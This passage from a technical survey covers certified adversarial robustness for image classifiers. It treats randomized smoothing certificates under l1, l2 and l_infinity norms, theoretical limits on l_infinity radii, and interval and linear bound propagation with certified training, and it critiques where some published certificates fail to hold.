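| CIFAR-10 | Uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform, stability training, pre-training on ImageNet | 74% | 62% | 48% | 40% | 33% |

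No single model achieves all the results in a row, because the best σ changes with the radius. An l1 radius of 4 allows the attacker only 1,020 brightness steps in total. That is enough to turn four colour values from black to white, but spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, it is less than a hundredth of a step per value.

Other noise with cube-shaped level sets matched uniform noise but didn't beat it. The formulas predict this, since noise whose density falls off exponentially with the largest coordinate has almost the same l1 radius as uniform noise for equal σ and an image-sized input. For l2, several kinds of noise with spherical level sets came close to the Gaussian but didn't beat it.

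At least at small radii, choosing the right noise matters less than having a good base classifier. The l2 results on ImageNet with diffusion denoisers also hold for l1 at the same radius. The best of them, 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, are well above the 2020 results with uniform noise. At radius 2.0, uniform noise is still better, with 48% against 40%. A defender who needs only a small l1 radius on photographs can therefore use an existing l2 certificate. Uniform noise with a modern denoiser might do better than either.

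### An l1 certificate with no sampling error

For digital images, an l1 certificate can do without random sampling altogether. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, replaced added noise with what they call splitting noise. For each pixel value between 0 and 1, their method draws a split point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, with λ at least 0.5. The split point divides the range from 0 to 1 into two pieces, and the method replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it. If s is above 1 there is no split, and the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original value. (Smaller λ needs several splits, but the idea is the same.)

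Changing pixel i by δ_i affects its noisy version only if the split point falls between the old value and the new one, which happens with probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability that any pixel of the noisy image changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Each class's share of the vote can change by at most this amount, so the prediction cannot change within an l1 radius of λ(p_A − p_B), where p_B is the runner-up's share. With p_B = 1 − p_A, this is the same formula as for uniform noise.

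Adding up probabilities this way is valid even if the split points depend on each other, so Levine and Feizi draw a single random number and add a fixed offset for each pixel to get its split point. An ordinary image has 256 brightness levels, so only about 2λ × 255 values of the random number give different results, and the method tries them all. This takes 441 runs of the network at σ = 0.5 and about 3,100 at σ = 3.5, compared with the usual 100,000. The vote shares are exact, so sampling error cannot make the certificate wrong.

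This shortcut doesn't work with ordinary uniform noise. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixels that always receive the same noise, with λ = 0.5. The base classifier returns class A when the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Because the shared noise cancels out, it always returns A on the input (0.8, 0.2) and never on (0.6, 0.4). The l1 distance between these inputs is only 0.4, but the formula for uniform noise would have certified a radius of 0.5.

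On CIFAR-10, the deterministic method certified 51% of images at radius 2.0 and 36% at radius 4.0, compared with 47% and 27% for uniform noise in the paper's rerun, both without extra data. At σ = 3.5, the method took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 for uniform noise. Some of the accuracy gain at high noise comes from the simpler representation. At σ = 3.5, more than 90% of pixels carry no information about the original image. Splitting noise sets all of these pixels to 0.5, while a network given uniform noise has to learn to ignore a wide range of values. The certificate assumes that the attacker's image uses the same 256 pixel levels, so a system that accepts arbitrary decimal values needs to round them first.

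Lin and colleagues use a different method to reduce the sampling for Gaussian noise. They approximate the network by a linear function near the input, fit a probability distribution to the network's noisy outputs, and sample from that distribution instead of running the network again. This is fast, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution. The certificate also depends on how well that distribution matches the network's real votes, and they offer a separate theoretical argument for the match. Levine and Feizi's method doesn't need this argument because it counts the votes directly.

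### Unequal noise across coordinates

So far every coordinate has received equally strong noise. This is wasteful if some coordinates matter more than others. For example, the object in a photograph is usually near the centre, so we can add more noise to the borders without hiding the object.

The proof needs only a change of units. If coordinate i receives noise scaled by s_i, divide that coordinate by s_i. In the new units all the noise has equal strength and the usual certificate applies, so the prediction is safe for every change δ with

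‖(δ₁/s₁, …, δ_d/s_d)‖_p < R,

where R is the radius for noise of scale 1. With Gaussian noise and the l2 norm this region is an ellipsoid. Suppose an input has two coordinates, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 on the first and 1.0 on the second, and p_A = 0.99. The attacker can then change the first coordinate alone by up to 0.58, or the second alone by up to 2.33. This is useful when the attacker's own limits differ between coordinates, since the defender can match the noise to them.

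The largest ordinary ball inside the region has radius R times the smallest s_i, or 0.58 here. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) therefore also measures the region by its volume, and reports a "proxy radius" of R times the geometric mean of the scales, which is 1.16 in the example. A change of length 1.0 in the first coordinate is shorter than the proxy radius but lies outside the certified region, so the proxy radius is not a certified radius, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

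In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) extended the change of units to many combinations of noise and norm. They tested a fixed pattern with weaker noise in the centre of the image, and a pattern that a network learned once for the whole dataset. Both patterns give sound certificates, and in some cases they greatly increased the volume of the certified region. But the ordinary radius improved only slightly, and the fixed pattern made it worse on CIFAR-10. This radius is hard to increase much because the smallest scale sets it.

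### Noise that depends on the input

Tuning the noise separately for each image gives much larger gains, but it easily breaks the certificate. The smoothing proof compares the distribution of noisy copies around x with the same distribution shifted to x + δ. If the system computes its noise settings from the input, it will compute different settings for x + δ, and the proof no longer applies.

In high dimension, even a slight difference in noise level matters. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has an l2 length of about 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. With σ = 0.525, the typical length is 29.1. A base classifier could distinguish the two noise levels from a single noisy copy about 97% of the time, and could return a different class for each. A proof that covers every base classifier has to allow for this. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann showed in *Intriguing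 Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) that earlier methods with input-dependent noise had no valid guarantee, and that in high dimension σ can vary only slowly from one input to the next.

ANCER tunes the noise scales for each test image to make the certified region as large as possible. With uniform noise, it certified 84% of CIFAR-10 images at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 63% at 1.0, compared with 75% and 46% for noise with fixed, equal scales. The gap at radius 1.0 overstates ANCER's advantage, because Eiras and colleagues tried only three noise levels for the baseline, and Yang and colleagues had already reached 60% at that radius with more levels and stability training.

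To keep its certificates valid, ANCER stores every image it has certified along with the certified region. A later input that falls inside a stored region gets the stored prediction, and in the reported results the system abstains whenever two regions overlap. Predictions therefore depend on the order in which images arrive, and an image is protected only after the system has processed the unaltered version. In a typical attack the system receives only the altered version, and certified accuracy on clean test images doesn't measure performance in that case.

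Hong and colleagues report the highest l1 figures on CIFAR-10, including 66% at radius 2.0 with Gaussian noise and 46% at radius 4.0 with Laplace noise. For these results, they use a small network to compute the noise settings from each clean image, and they assume in the certificate that the same settings apply to every altered version. They argue that this is sound because a certificate concerns the clean input. The theorem does hold for a classifier with settings fixed in advance, but a deployed system that receives an altered image can't recover the original's settings.

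Their settings also include an offset that the system adds to the image, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the small network is an ordinary, fragile classifier that adds a different strong pattern for each class, and the base classifier only has to recognise the pattern. Every clean image would get a radius near the sampling cap, yet a tiny change to the image could change the pattern and therefore the prediction. The method doesn't rule this out, and Hong and colleagues observe that their network produces large offsets to compensate for strong noise. Their per-image figures shouldn't be compared with the l1 results of Yang and colleagues or Levine and Feizi, which remain the best.

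*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the noise level can vary soundly if it stays constant within the certified region. The system uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list and a second one, smoothed with that σ, to classify the image. Each has its own certified radius. The prediction is safe within the smaller of the two, and the failure probabilities add up. The proofs were checked in the proof assistant Lean.

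The benefit is that one system can certify images at both small and large radii. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned system certified 60.6% of images at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 47.8% and 24.0%. So a defender who cares about one particular radius is still better off with a fixed noise level. Sun and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise with a single σ per image, but the reasoning would work just as well for uniform noise or a short list of unequal patterns, because the system is identical to one with fixed noise inside the region where the choice stays constant.

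The noise can also depend on the input by accident. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count votes only from the rest. The discarding rule is fixed, but the mix of surviving copies changes with the input. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give an example with a single coordinate and σ = 1. The filter keeps only values below −1, where the classifier returns class 0, and above 1, where it returns class 1. At the input −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes. Putting this share into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. They found the same kind of error in a released system, with confirmed label changes inside the stated radius.

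The repair requires no extra runs of the network. The defender divides each class's votes by the total number of copies drawn, including the discarded ones, and uses the formula with both p_A and p_B. In the example, the shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, which give a radius of exactly 0.1. If the filter accepts a convex set of inputs, such as a box of valid pixel values, the usual formula is safe without the repair.

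## Why smoothing gives small l_infinity radii, and attempts to get round the limit

Uniform noise gave larger l1 certificates than Gaussian noise, which gave reason to hope that some other noise would do the same for l_infinity. Limits on attackers are often stated in that norm. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, considers an attacker who can change certain measurements of a network connection by up to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30 each on a normalised scale. Its certificate covers an l2 ball, and the paper warns that this is not a full l_infinity certificate.

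In 2020, three groups proved limits on how much any choice of noise can narrow this gap for high-dimensional inputs. Their theorems rely on different assumptions, which determine which approaches might still work.

### A classifier that only adds up pixels

Kumar and colleagues have the simplest proof. Take a base classifier that adds up all d values of the noisy image and returns class A if the total is below some threshold, and class B otherwise. The noise is independent in each coordinate with standard deviation σ, so its variances add up and the noise in the total has standard deviation σ√d. An l_infinity attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the attack moves the total by

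εd / (σ√d) = ε√d / σ.

For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, raising every pixel value by one brightness step (1/255) moves their sum by 3.04 standard deviations. If a classifier thresholds this sum and its vote is p_A = 0.99, the threshold is only 2.33 standard deviations away, so this invisible change flips the prediction. A certificate based on the vote alone must hold for this classifier too, so it can't cover even one brightness step. The largest l_infinity radius it can certify is σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d, which is 0.76/255 here, and Gaussian smoothing achieves it by converting the l2 radius.

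For other noise, the threshold can lie further out. Chebyshev's inequality limits how far, because it bounds the chance that a random quantity lands many standard deviations from its mean. This gives a limit for all noise that is independent, identically distributed and symmetric in each coordinate:

ε ≤ σ/(2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the limit for ImageNet is 2.3/255, so no noise of this kind could improve on Gaussian noise by more than a factor of three.

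Smoothing probably can't achieve even that factor, because Chebyshev's inequality has to cover noise that is almost always tiny and very occasionally enormous. For any ordinary noise, such as Laplace noise, the sum of 150,528 independent draws is almost exactly Gaussian, and the limit is again about 0.76/255. The difference matters at high confidence, where the general formula becomes weak. At the sampling cap of p_A = 0.99993, the formula allows a radius of 28/255, which would be plenty. A second theorem by Kumar and colleagues lowers the limit to 4.1/255 for a family of noise that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform. Gaussian noise itself gives 1.25/255.

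Uniform noise, the best choice for l1, works very badly for l_infinity. An attacker who moves the cube of noisy copies along its diagonal shifts it along every axis at once, and in high dimension the old and new cubes barely overlap. The certified radius must be below 2λ/d, however large the majority in the vote. For σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, this bound is 0.003/255.

### Whether larger images can take more noise

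All these limits hold for a fixed σ and a fixed vote. A different noise might be easier for the network to classify under, raising p_A enough to offset the loss. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training networks on noise of several shapes, and found that for a given σ the shape made almost no difference to p_A.

The other possibility is to increase σ. If σ could grow in proportion to √d without lowering p_A, the l_infinity radius would stay constant. Higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, and when images differ only in resolution, this can be enough to keep the radius from shrinking. Kumar and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels and found that at σ = 0.12 the larger versions had l_infinity radii at least as large as the smaller versions, because the top class received a larger share of the votes.

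But people usually collect large images for tasks that need the detail. At σ = 0.25, the typical l2 radius was almost the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Because √d is 7 times larger for ImageNet, the l_infinity radius was nearly 7 times smaller.

### What the other two theorems add

Kumar and colleagues assume that the noise is independent across pixels. Blum and colleagues allow any noise distribution, as long as it is the same for every input. They require the noise to protect every possible base classifier whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than δ. A shift by any allowed attack can then change the probability of any event by at most δ, since otherwise the shift could change the smoothed prediction for some base classifier despite such a lead.

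The noise must therefore be wide in every direction in which the attacker can move far. An l_infinity attacker can move a Euclidean distance of about ε√d in at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions. Adding up the noise needed in all of them gives a lower bound on its expected squared length:

E‖η‖₂² ≥ ε²d²(1 − δ) / (800δ²).

Here η is the noise. Blum and colleagues also show that the variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that dividing an l2 radius by √d is almost optimal.

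The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the required noise grows with d, because its constant is too loose to settle any particular case. For ε = 8/255 on ImageNet and a lead of 0.98, the formula requires root-mean-square noise of only 0.06 per pixel value, while Gaussian smoothing needs 5.2. The theorem doesn't rule out other noise that would work at a level between these two.

Yang and colleagues raise another objection, that a lower bound on the noise doesn't directly show that the smoothed classifier is useless. Their own theorem therefore includes a condition on usefulness. It also allows the noise to depend on the input in any way. They call a smoothing scheme (ε, s, ℓ)-useful if it satisfies two conditions:

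- **Robustness.** If a base classifier gives a class at least 1/2 + s of the vote at some input, the class keeps at least half of the vote at every input within distance ε.
- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least a distance 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares at the two inputs that differ by at least ℓ.

The first condition keeps the noise distributions of nearby inputs close together, and the second keeps those of distant inputs apart. Whether both can hold depends on how well the attacker's norm fits into the space of probability distributions. Yang and colleagues measure this with the norm's cotype-2 constant, C₂. If each vector in a list is given a random plus or minus sign and the results are added, the average length of the sum, multiplied by C₂, is at least the square root of the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. C₂ is the smallest number for which this is true of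 every list.

For example, take d vectors that each change a different pixel by 1. The square root of their summed squared lengths is √d in either norm. In l2 the signed sum also has length √d, so a constant of 1 is enough. In l_infinity the signed sum has length only 1, because an attacker who changes every pixel pays no more than one who changes a single pixel. So C₂ is at least √d. Probability distributions behave much more like l2 in this respect, and any attempt to represent l_infinity distances by distances between distributions distorts some of them by a factor of about √d. The theorem makes this precise:

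ε ≤ K · (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C₂,

provided that s/ℓ is below a constant c. Neither K nor c has a stated value, so the theorem gives no figure for ImageNet. It is also a theorem about two classes, but it carries over to current methods with more classes, because they bound the winner and the runner-up separately.

| Theorem | Noise it covers | Other assumptions | Result for l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
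| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, identical and symmetric in each coordinate | Certificate uses only p_A and p_B; p_A at least 1/2 | Radius at most proportional to σ/√d |
| Blum and colleagues | Any distribution that is the same for all inputs | Must protect every base classifier | Noise per pixel at least proportional to ε√d |
| Yang and colleagues | Any, including noise that depends on the input | Two classes; inputs at distance 1 stay distinguishable | Radius at most proportional to 1/√d |

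Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition is fairly demanding for images, though they call it very mild. Two photographs that differ in one pixel value, black in one and white in the other, are at l_infinity distance 1, and the condition requires that some classifier can still tell them apart through the noise. A classifier of cats and dogs doesn't need to do this. Gaussian noise that grows with √d violates the condition but may leave the cat recognisable. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out large l_infinity radii on very redundant images, such as the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. For ordinary photographs, the comparison with ImageNet is better evidence that the limit is real.

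### Using the gradient of the vote

The pixel-adding classifier is a poor model of a neural network. Ruling it out might allow a much larger certificate, and the theorems don't apply to certificates that use more than vote shares. Yang and colleagues mention an early attempt that computed many statistics of the base classifier and took 100 times as long. The attempts below all use additional information, and none has come close to 8/255 on ImageNet.

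*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the gradient of the winning class's vote share. The base classifier's answers jump from one class to another, but its vote share under Gaussian noise changes smoothly with the input, so the same noisy copies can be used to estimate the gradient. The estimate is the average of all the noise vectors, with a vector set to zero if its copy did not get class A, divided by σ².

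The usual certificate assumes the worst case, a half-space classifier, which has the steepest possible gradient for its vote share. If the measured gradient is less steep, the real classifier isn't a half-space, and the certified radius can be larger. The new worst case is a classifier that labels everything between two parallel planes as class A.

This helps the l2 radius most when the gradient is exactly zero. In that case, the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.68σ at p_A = 0.6, but only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at p_A = 0.99. For ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the second gain increases the l_infinity radius from 0.76/255 to 0.85/255.

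The gradient's direction could help far more. Suppose the base classifier depends on a single pixel. The gradient then has one nonzero entry and the greatest possible length. Together, the gradient and the vote share identify the classifier exactly. Changing the other pixels doesn't help the attacker, so the l_infinity radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), 388 times the usual value on ImageNet. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that the vote share and all its derivatives at one input determine the vote everywhere. With enough derivatives, a certificate could in principle cover the whole region where class A keeps more than half of the vote.

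The obstacle is the number of samples. Estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet photograph. The l2 certificate needs only the gradient's Euclidean length, which takes far fewer samples to estimate. But an l_infinity certificate also needs the gradient's l1 norm, and the number of samples needed to estimate that grows in proportion to d. Mohapatra and colleagues call this impractical and instead divide the l2 radius by √d. As a demonstration, they computed l_infinity certificates on CIFAR-10 with 4 million samples per image, 40 times the usual number, and the improvement was small.

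### Sampling from a second noise distribution

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure the vote under the smoothing noise and under a second kind of noise. In their ImageNet experiments, the second kind is the smoothing noise restricted to vectors below a certain length.

The benefit comes from classifiers that make all their mistakes on the longer noise vectors. Suppose p_A is 0.6 and the classifier is always right on the shorter half of the noise vectors. The second measurement then rules out a half-space classifier with the same p_A, which would be wrong on about 40% of the shorter vectors because, in high dimension, the length of a noise vector is nearly independent of which side of a plane it falls on.

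Li and colleagues prove that if the base classifier classifies an input correctly under every noise vector up to a length that covers a fixed share of Gaussian noise, the certified l2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d. Dividing by √d gives an l_infinity radius of 0.02σ, which does not shrink as images get larger. This radius is 2.6/255 for σ = 0.5, and reaching 8/255 would take σ = 1.57.

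The theorem also needs an unusual smoothing noise. An ordinary Gaussian noise vector has nearly constant length in high dimension, and Li and colleagues prove that no certificate can grow with √d under such noise. They instead use a distribution with the same average squared length but a much wider spread of lengths.

In practice, a defender can't confirm from samples that a classifier is right on *all* short noise vectors. Even if 50,000 samples show no mistakes, the confidence bound has to allow for a few mistakes, and Li and colleagues found that this allowance quickly suppresses the growth with √d. Their gains on ImageNet are modest. Consistency training, used in the last two columns, teaches the network to give similar answers on different noisy copies of an image.

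| l2 radius | Equivalent l_infinity radius | Noise training, one distribution | Noise training, two distributions | Consistency training, one distribution | Consistency training, two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 33.2% | 35.3% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 13.7% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 3.6% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 10.4% |

Both methods used 100,000 samples in total, so the gain required no extra runs of the network. But all of these results use the unusual noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training does about as well or slightly better without the second distribution. Diffusion denoisers have since reached 40% at l2 radius 2.0. Nobody seems to have combined these denoisers with a second distribution, and existing ones are designed for Gaussian noise.

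### Splitting the image in two

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the input dimension by dividing the pixels of an image into two interleaved sub-images. They add noise to each sub-image, classify the two separately and add up the vote shares. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so each sub-image still shows most of the picture. An unrelated method by Sun and colleagues, which chooses a noise level for each image, is also called dual randomized smoothing.

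An attacker now has to overturn the combined vote of two classifiers, each of which sees only part of the change. With vote shares p₁ and p₂ for the winning class, the certified l2 radius is

R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both shares equal the p_A of an ordinary smoothed classifier, this is √2 times the ordinary radius. Xia and colleagues report substantially better l2 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

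For l_infinity, the gain is also at most a factor of √2. In the ImageNet example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius rises from 0.76/255 to 1.08/255, and only if the classifiers do as well on half the pixels as on all of them. Xia and colleagues say their upper bound falls at a rate of 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the two halves, and contrast this with 1/√d. But when the halves are equal, their rate is 2√2/√d, which differs from 1/√d only by a constant factor.

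They also write that the ordinary l2 radius falls as 1/√d, which seems to contradict the Gaussian formula. The claim comes from an upper bound of 5/√d times the length of a typical noise vector. At a fixed noise level σ per pixel, that length grows as √d, so the bound stays constant as images grow. The l2 radius falls only if σ also falls, as in their plot of the bounds, which sets σ to 1/√d.

### Keeping only feasible noisy inputs

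Real images have pixel values between 0 and 1, but Gaussian noise often produces values outside this range. A certificate might improve if the noisy copies were all valid images. Khilji and colleagues proved that the usual formula stays valid for such copies. The defender can generate them by drawing each pixel separately from a Gaussian truncated at 0 and 1. Sampling whole noisy copies of a photograph until one had every value in range would take far too long.

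The l2 radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the l_infinity radius is still smaller by a factor of √d. The method may even do worse than ordinary Gaussian noise. Near the middle of the range, a value drawn from the cut-off Gaussian with σ = 0.5 carries about as much information about the original pixel as a value with ordinary Gaussian noise of σ = 0.93. The base classifier therefore has less information to work with, but the formula still uses σ = 0.5 to compute the radius.

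Khilji and colleagues also derive a certificate for some non-convex sets. It requires a proven limit on how widely the retained copies spread around their mean, for every input it must account for. They tested it on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10. Their filter kept a noisy copy only if its component along one learned direction fell in one of two bands.

| Certificate at σ = 0.25 | Images certified at l2 radius 0.2 | At 0.5 |
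|---|---|---|
| Filtered, using the limit on the spread | 892 | 381 |
| Filtered, counting discarded copies in the total | 725 | 0 |
| No filter | 948 | 529 |

The limit on the spread clearly helps a defender who has to filter, but not filtering is even better. On images of this size, the two l2 radii correspond to l_infinity radii of 0.9/255 and 2.3/255. A second experiment, which discards copies on which a released classifier is unsure, gave a similar result. At l2 radius 0.5, a valid certificate covered 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images with the filter and 39.2% without it.

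### Using the slope of the base classifier

A network whose scores change only gradually can't jump from one class to the other at a boundary, as a half-space classifier does. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* to enlarge the l2 certificate. They average the network's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, instead of counting votes. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, the score of class A can fall from 1 to 0 only over a distance of at least 1/L, so the worst case is a ramp of width 1/L instead of a step.

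The gain depends on how wide the ramp is compared with the noise. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12, the values Delattre and colleagues use as an illustration, the ramp is about twice as wide as the noise's standard deviation, and the formula gives a radius about 18% larger when the vote is nearly tied. At σ = 0.5 the gain is 1%, because the noise already blurs the step more than the ramp does. A large l_infinity radius on a photograph needs a lot of noise, so the method adds little there.

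It also needs a proven value for L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives about 10 billion for a standard ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.5, which makes the ramp far too narrow to matter. Delattre and colleagues therefore used gradient ascent to search for the steepest slope near each input, and found 19 for the same network. But a search can miss a steeper slope, so this estimate may be too low. They say the larger radii they report are approximations, not guarantees.

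For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the product of the layers' constants is 6 and the search found 4.8. The proven value is good enough to use, since L = 6 and σ = 0.12 give a sound certificate that is about 8% larger near a tie. For ordinary networks, we still lack a proven bound on the slope close to a particular input. Computing one requires analysing the network's layers and weights, which smoothing was designed to avoid.

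## Bounding the network layer by layer for l_infinity adversaries

Bound propagation uses the network's layers and weights, which smoothing doesn't use, so the limits on smoothing noise don't apply to it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, methods designed for l_infinity clearly beat converted l2 certificates, but these methods require small networks and special training.

### Passing a box through the network

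An l_infinity ball is a box, because each input value can move by up to ε whatever the others do. Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses the outputs of each layer in another box. A box has a centre μ and a radius r, which lists the half-width in each coordinate. For an affine layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b, Melis and colleagues give the rule

μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r,

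where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The signs don't affect the radius because the attacker can push each input in either direction. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, never decreases as its input grows. IBP therefore applies it to the lower limit μ − r and the upper limit μ + r separately.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values (0.5, 0.2), and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The first layer has two neurons:

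z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂
z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6

Their centres are 0.8 and 0.1, and their radii are 0.3 and 0.2. So z₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and z₂ between −0.1 and 0.3. After the ReLU, the second interval runs from 0 to 0.3. The last layer computes the margin, the winning class's score minus the runner-up's:

m = ReLU(z₁) − 2·ReLU(z₂)

IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, but certifying the prediction requires a positive bound. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, states this rule as a theorem.

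The prediction is in fact robust. The first neuron reaches 0.5 only at the image (0.4, 0.3), and the second reaches 0.3 only at (0.6, 0.3). No single image produces both values, and the smallest margin over the whole box is 0.3.

### How the attacker's norm enters

The same method works for other norms. If a neuron has weights w and the attacker can change its input by up to ε in the lp norm, the neuron's output moves by at most ε‖w‖_q, where lq is the dual norm, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. This bound follows from Hölder's inequality, on which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) bases a general robustness certificate. With weights (3, 4) and a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move the output by at most 0.7 under the l_infinity norm, 0.5 under l2 and 0.4 under l1.

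| Attacker's norm | Best change | Dual norm of the weights | Largest move of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | (0.1, 0.1) | l1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
| l2 | (0.06, 0.08) | l2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| l1 | (0, 0.1) | l_infinity: 4 | 0.4 |

These limits are exact for each neuron of the first layer. In later layers IBP uses boxes, which fit an l2 ball badly. Suppose the first layer only copies the two pixels, and a neuron in the second layer has weights (3, 4). Against an l2 attacker each copy moves by at most 0.1, so IBP gives a limit of 0.7 for the second-layer neuron's movement, although the true limit is 0.5. If the neuron adds up d copied pixels, IBP overestimates its movement by a factor of √d, or 388 for an ImageNet photograph. Against an l_infinity attacker, IBP's limits for these neurons are exact, because the copied pixels can reach every corner of the box.

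Boxes are also useful outside images. They can enclose the vectors for a word and its synonyms, and they match how decision trees split a table one column at a time.

### How the error builds up

Even for l_infinity, boxes become too wide after the first layer. Suppose two neurons copy x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but IBP returns the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the copies as independent.

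This error can grow exponentially with depth. A layer that rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees multiplies the radius of a square box by 1.41. Eight such layers return every pair to its original values, but the final box is 16 times as wide as the first. The orthogonal matrices that work well in l2 Lipschitz networks can therefore give very loose bounds under IBP.

Recurrent networks have the same problem because they apply one step repeatedly along a sequence. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) shows that disks can replace boxes when the rotation doesn't depend on the input. The error then stays within a factor of π/2, however long the sequence is.

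### Linear bounds and branching

CROWN, a tighter form of bound propagation, tracks how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards through the network.

In the two-pixel example, z₁ is always positive, so the ReLU doesn't change it. Between z₂ = −0.1 and z₂ = 0.3, the other ReLU lies below the line 0.75z₂ + 0.075. The margin is therefore at least

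z₁ − 1.5z₂ − 0.15 = 0.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.75.

At the original image this expression equals 0.5, and the attacker can lower it by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 2.5) = 0.3. The margin is therefore at least 0.2, which certifies the prediction. CROWN applies the dual norm to a single combined weight vector at the input, so it also loses less precision than IBP against an l2 attacker.

The straight line still adds some error for each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. Branch and bound removes this error by treating the two cases separately. If z₂ is positive, the margin is 1.2 − 3x₂, which is at least 0.3. If z₂ is negative, the margin is z₁, which is at least 0.5. The exact minimum margin is the smaller of these bounds, 0.3. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of such ReLUs, so in practice each image has a time limit. Melis and colleagues first attack the image, then try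 IBP and CROWN, and use branch and bound only if those fail, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Branching can make a large difference at small radii. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP. At 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.4% of images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.2%. At 8/255, branch and bound raised it only from 34.6% to 35.4%.

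These tools still fail on networks without certified training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, examined a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples at 2/255. The network withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 73.3% of test images, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

### Training for narrow intervals

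Certified training changes the weights so that the intervals stay narrow. For each training image, IBP computes a lower bound on the margin between the right class and every other class, and the training loss uses these bounds in place of the actual margins. Minimising this loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause. Training usually starts with ε = 0 and increases it gradually, because the intervals of an untrained network are too wide to learn from.

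Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds has usually produced worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds being harder to optimise. In the usual version of CROWN, for example, the lower line for an undecided ReLU is either flat or has slope 1, whichever leaves less area between it and the upper line. A tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the loss jump, whereas interval bounds change continuously.

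The results of Kaulen and colleagues suggest that this depends on the radius. They tested CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final scores. After careful tuning, it certified 60.9% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for plain IBP. At 8/255 it was a percentage point behind plain IBP, and with its best settings, intervals had almost entirely replaced the linear bounds by the end of training.

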